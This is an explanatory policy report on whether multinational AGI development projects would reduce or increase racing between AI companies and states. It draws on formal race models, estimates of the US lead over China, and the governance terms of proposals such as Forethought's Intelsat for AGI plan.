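# Whether international AI development projects reduce or increase racing between developers and states

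## What international AI projects are, and what racing means

An international AI project is a project to develop advanced AI, sponsored and overseen by the governments of several countries. Supporters' main argument is usually that companies and states competing to build powerful AI may rush and neglect safety work, and that a shared project could relieve the pressure to rush. Critics reply that a shared project could concentrate capability, speed up AI development overall, or provoke the countries it leaves out.

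Some supporters concede part of the critics' case. Forethought, a research group that tentatively favours an international project, lists effects on racing among both the advantages and the drawbacks in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It expects such a project to have a better chance of a monopoly than private companies under regulation, which could reduce racing. But the project it has in mind is a coalition of democracies, which would be less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

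Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do. Forethought adds that the system must do those tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites a looser description, under which highly autonomous systems need only outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two authors writing about the first AGI may therefore have different systems in mind.

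### Racing: speed and safety work

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a developer or state would choose if it had no rivals. A developer can do one without the other. For example, a company might plan to test a new model for six months but release it after six weeks because a competitor is about to release one. It is racing by doing less safety work, even though it trained the model no faster than it wanted to. A company that doubles its order for chips because a competitor did, and also doubles its safety staff, is racing only on speed.

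Writers on racing often don't distinguish speed from neglect of safety. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 Foresight Institute strategy meeting, treats race dynamics mainly as a cause of cutting corners on safety. It helps to judge a joint project's effects on speed and safety work separately, because a project can speed up development and still leave more room for safety work. Forethought accepts that its own plan, with much larger training runs than companies would pay for, would bring AGI sooner. It thinks this is worthwhile because the developers would gain the ability to stop and start. The plan would therefore count as increasing racing if only speed mattered, but as reducing it if only the room for safety work mattered.

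Rivalry reduces safety work mainly by leaving developers less time for it. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a front-runner that wants to pause at some critical level of capability to build and test safeguards. It can do so if its lead is long, but if competitors are close behind, a less careful developer may overtake it during the pause. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sees this problem in the current field, where many companies have similar levels of capability and little time to spare. He also admits that nobody knows how far safety and capability will trade off in the end.

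Competition also affects product design. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a direct internet connection and more computing power make a system more capable and more attractive to customers. Safer designs give up some of this capability and appeal, a loss that researchers call a "safety tax". In a competitive market, a developer that accepts this loss will lose business to one that does not.

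Racing, as defined above, is a problem only if AGI is unusually dangerous. Bostrom describes the alternative view that AGI is one more general-purpose technology, in which case competition brings faster progress and lower prices, and there is little reason to reduce it.

The definition also depends on how fast a developer would work, and how long it would test, if it had no rivals. Nobody can measure this, because every leading developer has rivals. Not all haste is racing, since a monopolist might also hurry to earn revenue or make medical discoveries. Claims that a project would reduce or increase racing therefore rely on formal models, on what developers and officials say about their motives, and on joint projects in other fields.

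### Companies, states, and states acting through companies

Companies compete for customers and capital. Bostrom describes the typical case, in which one company declines to build a profitable product because it believes the product would harm society, and another company builds it instead.

States compete over security and economic independence. Bostrom thinks a country with the means, such as China, might pursue its own AGI project even if it held large stakes in American companies and trusted the US government to respect its property. The United States could still restrict sales of the best systems, and a government that depended on them would have no good way to respond.

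States also compete through companies. A host government can give a developer subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from regulation, and can hinder its competitors, for example by limiting their access to advanced chips. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to run its own frontier AI effort, which suggests that rivalry between states has so far worked largely through private firms. Companies can also pressure governments. Bostrom notes that an AI company facing a shutdown at home can invoke Chinese competition to fend it off.

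A project that eases one of these rivalries may not ease the others. A merger of every American AI company would end their competition for customers, but the American and Chinese governments could remain as suspicious of each other as before. A treaty between the two governments would not stop companies in either country from competing hard within its limits.

### Which projects count, and how they differ

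Forethought's definition of an international project requires several governments to sponsor and meaningfully oversee it. This excludes a "Manhattan Project for AI" sponsored only by the United States. It also excludes an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the inspectorate would check other developers' systems and build none. Bostrom's preferred approach, which he calls open global investment, doesn't qualify either, because people and governments around the world would buy shares in AI companies that remained private businesses under the law of their host country.

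The two features of an international AI project that matter most for racing are its membership and whether members may still conduct frontier training outside it. Frontier training means training AI systems at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. A global project includes every leading AI power, above all the United States and China, while a bloc project leaves out at least one of them. Members of a sole-developer project forbid frontier training outside it, while an additional project works alongside existing developers.

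Brundage notes that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves both points, among others, unspecified, and he warns that different choices may lead to very different outcomes. The choice about outside training is easy to overlook, but it matters even for a large joint project. Bostrom argues that a CERN for AI would use up much of the world's computing power and talent, but that competing companies would still exist and powerful countries would still have reasons to run national projects. He doubts that any currently feasible version would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. He argues that a global monopoly would require a separate, binding agreement in which every capable state gives up its own project and stops its companies from building frontier AI.

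A bloc can also adopt such a ban, but the ban binds only the bloc's members, so the bloc still has rivals if any capable state stays outside it.

### The main proposals

Four proposals come up most often, and three of them take their names from older institutions.

- CERN is the particle physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of research on a scale that no single country could afford.
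- Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network, with votes for each member roughly in proportion to its investment and use.
- Airbus began in the 1960s as an industrial consortium that French and German leaders put together, because no single European company could compete with Boeing.
- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) has no single model, though Hausenloy and colleagues compare it with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

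Airbus differs from the other examples because its founders wanted to create a stronger competitor. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) has the same aim, presenting a shared frontier laboratory as a third way for countries that would otherwise depend on a few American companies or on China. By contrast, *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, presents it as the alternative to a race between corporations. The proposal includes a worldwide cap on computing power so that the consortium itself has nobody to race against.

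"CERN for AI" is the loosest of the four labels. Brundage uses it for a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies and eventually becomes the leading developer. He is unsure whether he wants to keep the term. The London think tank Chatham House discusses an institute for safety research that would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them. Such an institute would hardly count as an international AI project if it built no advanced AI of its own. The European Commission (2025) described InvestAI, its public-private fund for large European computing centres, as "akin to a CERN for AI".

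| Proposal | Members | Frontier training outside the project | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | All states may join; the United States and China could lead it | Forbidden | Global, sole-developer |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | A small coalition of countries and companies that grows | Left open | Bloc at first; sole-developer or additional |
| CERN for AI (Chatham House) | Left open | No ban | Additional |
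| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The United States and eight partners; others may join, China included | Forbidden to members | Bloc at first, sole-developer |
| Airbus for AI (Public AI) | Countries other than the United States and China | No ban | Bloc, additional |

The membership entries describe intended membership. Intelsat for AGI, in which the United States would hold just over half the votes, would become a global project if China and any other leading power accepted the invitation to join. MAGIC could start as a bloc. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries might first impose national bans and then build a treaty on them, though they leave open whether such a regime is politically feasible. In both cases, the effect on racing would depend on which states had joined at the time, and it could change greatly once the last important state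 joined.

### Where the idea came from

Writers usually cite the Baruch Plan of 1946 as the precedent. The United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, and that no country should do such work for itself. The plan, which failed, was in this report's terms a proposal for a global sole-developer project.

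In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration between developers would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety, lower the risk of violent conflict, help researchers share ideas about how to control a machine more intelligent than people, and spread the benefits more widely. He attributed both parts of racing, haste and underinvestment in safety, to the fear of coming second.

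In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for some coordination among the leading development efforts and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join, which would reduce the number of rivals. Alternatively, developers could remain separate but agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They did not choose between the two. They also proposed an inspection agency like the IAEA, and argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

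The proposals for MAGIC followed in October 2023. Later plans have mostly been less ambitious. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as a complement to the Manhattan Project and CERN because it shows several states building a commercially important technology together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the Intelsat for AGI plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States run the project from day to day, which makes the plan easier for the United States to accept. By 2025, Bostrom had come to think it very unlikely that the United States, China and other capable states would all close their own efforts in favour of one project, and he proposed shareholding in companies as a more practical route.

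### How things stand in late 2026

The leading companies still compete, and so do the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). These plans do not include building AI together. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

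Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AI effort, and the joint ventures that Europeans announced in late 2026 have not changed that. CERN plans to build an AI model with the French company Mistral, but CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes a model for collider physics, trained on simulated particle collisions. Seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December to work on models of the physical world and tools for science, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports. It is due to start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. At the close of the Paris conference where the countries launched it, President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet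 Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

With no frontier project to observe, the debate turns on effects that such a project could have:

- **Merging:** A project that absorbs existing developers changes how many of them compete.
- **Lead:** Members that pool chips, money and researchers may gain a longer lead, which they can spend on safety work or on further progress.
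- **Shared cost:** Members that split the bill and share results face different incentives to invest, partly because sharing changes the spillover, the part of one developer's results that rivals can use without paying for it.
- **Reaction of outsiders:** A leading power outside the project may speed up, interfere, negotiate or ask to join.
- **New entrants:** Middle powers, states with money, skills or key suppliers but no developer level with the leading American and Chinese ones, may build a project that becomes one more competitor.
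- **Company competition:** Companies may compete for the project's contracts, or go on competing for customers outside it.
- **Breakout:** A member may use what it gained in the project to build advanced AI on its own.

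## Merging competitors into one project

The strongest argument for a joint project is that it turns rivals into partners who share the gain. Separate companies each profit by finishing first. If they merge and divide the project's earnings, neither gets a larger share by hurrying, and both still suffer if the system causes a disaster. The same argument applies to states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that trying to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation.

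*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically and concludes that the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors is to encourage groups to merge. Several later papers respond to this model.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and μ. Chance decides the number, and every value in the range is equally likely.
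2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions adds 1 point to its score, which skill can change by up to 10 points. If μ is 0.1, a careless team always beats a fully careful one, however skilled the careful team is.

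Enmity, written e, is how much a team minds another team's win. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. With e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Because e compares losing with a disaster, a team can detest its rival and still have a low e. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, on the fear that an atomic bomb might make the oceans explode. Compton's first reaction was that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, which puts his e close to 0 even though the rival was a wartime enemy.

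Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

- **Gain:** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner's AI is safe with probability s, and a safe AI is worth e more to the team if it is the team's own. The expected gain is εse/μ.
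- **Cost:** The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so. They stop when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Since s cannot exceed 1, s = min(1, μ/(ne)), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

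When μ = 1, five teams with enmity (e) of 1 choose a safety level of 1/5, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If they merge into two equally hostile teams, the risk falls to 50%. If the two teams also halve their enmity to 0.5, each takes full precautions and the risk is zero. Halving enmity among the original five teams without a merger would reduce the risk only to 60%.

A merger directly reduces n in the formula, and Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects, building trust and sharing technologies as ways to reduce e. If all the teams merge, the single team has no competitors and so no reason to take any risk. The model leaves out every other cause of disaster, such as a mistake by a team that is trying to be careful.

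The benefit of a partial merger depends heavily on μ. If μ is 0.2 instead of 1, cutting corners is so effective that even two teams do a great deal of it, and merging five hostile teams into two reduces the risk only from 96% to 90%.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for μ = 1:

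| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose. The extra danger of its own AI matters to it only if it wins, so cutting precautions adds little to the risk it expects to face. If every team happens to be weak, the winner will be one that has cut precautions.

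When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose two teams with enmity 0.5 learn that their capabilities are 0.62 and 0.60. The weaker team could win by taking slightly fewer precautions, so the stronger team cuts its own to stay ahead. The winner's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, here 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the risk of disaster is 96%. If the gap were 0.5, the stronger team could take full precautions, and the weaker team would gain nothing by cutting its own.

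The last row of the table matters most for a merger. Two friendly teams are perfectly safe only if they know nothing about their own strength or each other's. In practice, the remaining rivals would know something, so the risk would remain substantial, though lower than with five teams.

The effect of information also depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the Armstrong model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for races in which a small lead only improves the odds. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. They also find that information can increase or reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

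Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a high μ), only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is a weak objection to merging, because at that level of enmity two teams are more dangerous than five only when the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

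### Sharing the prize and sharing the decision

A merger ends the contest for the prize and puts one body in charge of the pace of development. An agreement to divide profits among separate companies would end the contest but leave each company to set its own pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the two effects separately in a model of AI companies during a period of very rapid progress.

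Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but two things push companies to hurry. A slower company is less likely to win the commercial prize, and each company counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, although a catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of them all. Gan's illustrative numbers give these probabilities of catastrophe:

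| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 53% |
| Three companies, each counting in full the danger its own research adds, but still competing for the prize | 33% |
| Three companies that choose separately, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 12% |
| One common rule for all three companies | 6% |

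On these figures, removing the reward for speed achieves most of what a full merger would, even if companies keep making their own decisions. Merging three companies into two achieves much less.

These results depend on the starting risk. Gan assumes a 75% risk for three racing companies, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25%, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. The common rule also stretches 18 months of progress to 69 months. If the companies would accept at most one year of delay, the best common rule reduces the risk only from 75% to 47%. A merged project would therefore need to accept long delays as well as have no competitors, and its member governments might not be willing to wait.

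Merging competitors could either slow deployment or speed it up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competition can cause firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage. But it can also cause them to wait, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than take the risk itself. In that case, merged firms might deploy sooner, since they can no longer leave the experiment to someone else.

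### Why a partial merger may not help

Most proposals would leave at least one capable rival outside the project, and Polborn gives a reason to doubt that such a partial merger helps at all. In his model, each player decides how many restrictions to put on a risky technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone, so the least restrained player determines the risk.

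A single developer chooses safer restrictions than competing developers do. But if developers value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe, competition can be most reckless when there are only two of them, because with many, a small loosening of restrictions is unlikely to change who wins and there is less reason to try it. Merging five such developers into two could therefore make the race more dangerous, and only merging the last two would remove the danger.

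The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about when carelessness does harm. In the Armstrong model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Adding teams lowers each one's chance of winning, so the expected harm from its cutting corners falls. In Polborn's model, the least careful player endangers everyone whether it wins or not. Armstrong's assumption fits a race in which the first AI decides the outcome, while Polborn's fits a world where several developers release powerful systems, which is closer to the current market.

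Polborn also finds that all players end up equally reckless, and that how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win. A merger among other players would not change how much this player wants to win.

### Unequal teams and the merged team's strength

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same chance of being capable, and a merger in their model only reduces the number of teams. A real merger pools chips, money and researchers, so the merged team should be stronger than its members were. The effect on racing therefore depends on which teams merge.

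The paper's formula for the case where everyone knows every team's capability shows why. Suppose three teams with enmity 1 have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the two strongest teams merge, and the merged team is only as capable as the old leader, the gap to the remaining team is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the two weaker teams merge instead and reach a capability of 0.85, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%.

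Another model, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests a similar danger. In it, a leader and a laggard may deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A weak laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A merger that made a weak laggard strong could remove this restraint.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which is an argument for merging competitors. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that when there are few competitors, more resources can improve safety because firms can do more safety work while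 also developing faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources have the opposite effect on risk when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. The firms also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. This suggests that a merged team's greater strength is more reassuring when few rivals remain after the merger.

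### What happens after the merger

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once and doesn't react to events during the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that teams may develop AI less safely when they fall behind. The paper also analyses a simple game in which each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe player's chance of disaster is between about 52% and 92%, the players can settle on both being safe or both being unsafe. In that range, rivals who trusted each other might stay safe without merging.

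The model also assumes that a merged team acts as one. Partners may still disagree about who controls the finished system, whose companies get the work, and whether the others will keep their promises. A country that doubts it will receive its share still cares who ends up in charge, much as a separate team cares about losing. A government that distrusts its partners might also keep a national programme in reserve if the rules allow it. A formal merger may therefore reduce enmity very little. The size of the reduction depends on how the partners divide votes and profits, and on how strictly they limit work outside the project.

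### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill worked out these terms most fully in January 2026, in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan, another essential chip producer, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Other governments and large companies could buy shares and join later.

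Members would share profits in proportion to their investment, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries that respect its rules, including non-members, and offers the remaining 23% to later investors. Companies could buy these shares but would get no votes.

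Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the AI's values, when to deploy a model, and changes to the treaty. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block one, although most founders would have very small shares.

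The plan gives the partners more say over how AI is used than over how fast it is developed, so in Gan's terms they share the prize more fully than the decision. The list of major decisions does not include when to start a training run. A responsible scaling policy, a set of rules linking further development to safety measures, would need a two-thirds majority of votes, but the United States could set much of the pace within that policy.

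Under the draft treaty, members would ban frontier training outside the project above a threshold of 10^27 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used to train a model. The project could change this threshold over time. Members could train models above it with the project's approval, under oversight to check that the models could not meaningfully automate AI research.

Because members might not trust each other, MacAskill proposes safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project. He would divide control of the trained models and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

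### How the plan compares with the alternatives

Forethought compares the international project with three other ways to develop AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A government project run by the United States alone | More limits on any one country's power; more legitimacy; formal sharing of benefits more likely; perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy; more participants, which could make security harder |
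| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly, which could reduce racing; perhaps better security | Concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less likely to include China |

The argument that merging rivals reduces racing favors an international project mainly over private companies, because a project run by the United States alone could merge the American companies just as well. An international project would improve on a US project only if the partners' resources produced a longer lead, and MacAskill warns that bureaucracy could instead make the international project fall behind. A UN-led project could reduce racing more if it brought in China.

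MacAskill's main doubts are that such an arrangement would be unusual, that it could be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and that it could concentrate power. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up progress relatively modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to get companies to make AI systems that do what their developers intend. If he is right about commercial incentives, competing companies would do much of the necessary safety work anyway, and merging them would prevent less harm than it does in the models.

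## Using a pooled lead to slow down

A project that leaves a capable rival outside might still make development safer if it gets far enough ahead. Countries that pool chips, money and researchers could build a long lead, then stop or slow down at dangerous points without being overtaken. Forethought expects large benefits from pauses of only a few months each. It adds that a longer lead could ease the pressure to develop dangerous military applications.

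An international project can use a pooled lead to slow down only if the lead is long enough and the project knows roughly how long it is, keeps rivals from closing it, and chooses to use it to proceed more cautiously.

### How much time safety work needs

Suppose a project is seven months ahead of a rival that develops as fast as the project does at full speed. If the project stops, the rival catches up in seven months. If the project continues at half speed, the rival needs 14 months. In both cases the project has given up seven months of progress by the time the rival catches up, so going slowly spreads the same total delay over a longer period.

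Writers disagree widely about how much delay would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, says he wants developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

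In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals people intend. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far too short for the slowdown he has in mind, so he considers international coordination probably necessary. If he is right, a bloc project could not gain enough time, however well it managed its lead.

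### How long current leads are

The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that it was several months or more.

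ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that these figures understate the lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this difference.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a much longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if they stopped Chinese companies from getting around chip export controls and copying American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

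| Comparison | Estimated lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models over open-weight models, which anyone can download, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| American over Chinese models, by public release | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| American over Chinese models, counting unreleased ones | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| American over Chinese models, if Chinese companies could not build on American work | 13–14 months | ChinaTalk |
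| American over Chinese models by 2028, with tighter controls | 12–24 months | Anthropic |

Other reports make the gap look much smaller because they measure it in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. These percentages don't show how long the follower would need to catch up, so a project can't use them to work out how long it could pause without losing its lead.

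The current lead is long enough for a pause of several months, the kind Forethought has in mind, but not for the year or two Amodei discusses.

### How much pooling could add

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months to the lead.

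Forethought wants its international project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If each doubling adds roughly three months to the lead, a threefold increase would add about five months and a tenfold increase about 11. This would extend today's seven-month lead to 12 to 18 months, within the range Amodei hopes for. The calculation is rough because it applies an estimate about companies' total computing power to the size of single training runs. It also assumes that rivals gain nothing from the project's progress.

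Money could be the first obstacle. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and recognises that governments might struggle to invest that much in a single project, let alone $10 trillion.

A project that gains its lead by going faster also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. If tenfold larger training runs bring the project to a dangerous level of capability 11 months early, and it then pauses for 11 months, it will move past that level on the same date as it would have without the larger runs. Safety researchers gain no time overall, but they get 11 months to study a more advanced system. The plan therefore makes sense only if research on that system is much more productive than research on earlier ones and the system is safe enough to keep during the pause.

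Members could avoid this problem by extending their lead without building AGI any sooner. Forethought's plan would bring in several countries that are essential to making advanced chips, so the members could slow rivals by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment.

### Knowing how long the lead is

A project that overestimates its lead may lose it by pausing too long. Suppose a project thinks it is nine months ahead and pauses for six. If its lead was really four months, it ends the pause two months behind.

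Even with public information, estimates of a lead have a wide margin of error. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag the best models by four months on average, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

Figures like these can differ because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a follower's model with the leader's next better or next worse one overstates or understates the gap, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' progress.

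Private information matters even more, because a rival company may not have shown its most capable model to anyone outside. TIME quotes the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim as saying, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

A rival's resources can also change faster than observers would expect from its published models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country that was far behind but suddenly obtains enough chips for a very large training run. The shortest construction time for a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A project in the middle of a long pause might therefore have only a few months' warning of a new competitor.

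### Keeping the lead

Followers can close part of a gap by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. One method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also use efficiency improvements the leader has already tested and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without distillation, which has cut the gap by about six and a half months. If rivals also recovered half of a project's additional lead, the larger training runs would extend the lead from seven months to only 10 to 12. Theft of the trained models or sabotage of data centres could shorten it further.

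A project can limit drafting by releasing its models later. ChinaTalk gives an example in which drafting gains Chinese companies about six months and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months. The Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between each side's best models may hardly change. A pause may shrink the lead by less than in the simple calculation above, because a rival that relies on the leader's progress slows down too.

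Companies are also making distillation harder. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its defences have cut the data others extract by 90–99%, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code, and rivals can train on those actions.

The evidence on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing is mixed. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to material for distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47, but part of that difference came from a recent change in how the index is calculated.

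An international project would have to balance protecting its lead against keeping other countries satisfied. Forethought's plan offers non-members cheap access to AI models if they agree not to train frontier models. This gives non-members a reason not to race, but it could also give rivals more outputs to copy.

### The Fudenberg–Koh model

A secure lead makes it possible to slow down, but the leader must also want to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two companies that care only about their own profits would hold back without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

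In the model, each company chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. At full speed, a company's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call it "pacing" when a company develops at speed g, so that its capability and the threshold rise at the same rate.

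A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable company is above the threshold, but not otherwise. It would permanently end both companies' profits. The rate at which disasters occur, λ, may rise as that company gets further above the threshold. The danger persists during a pause, until safety catches up.

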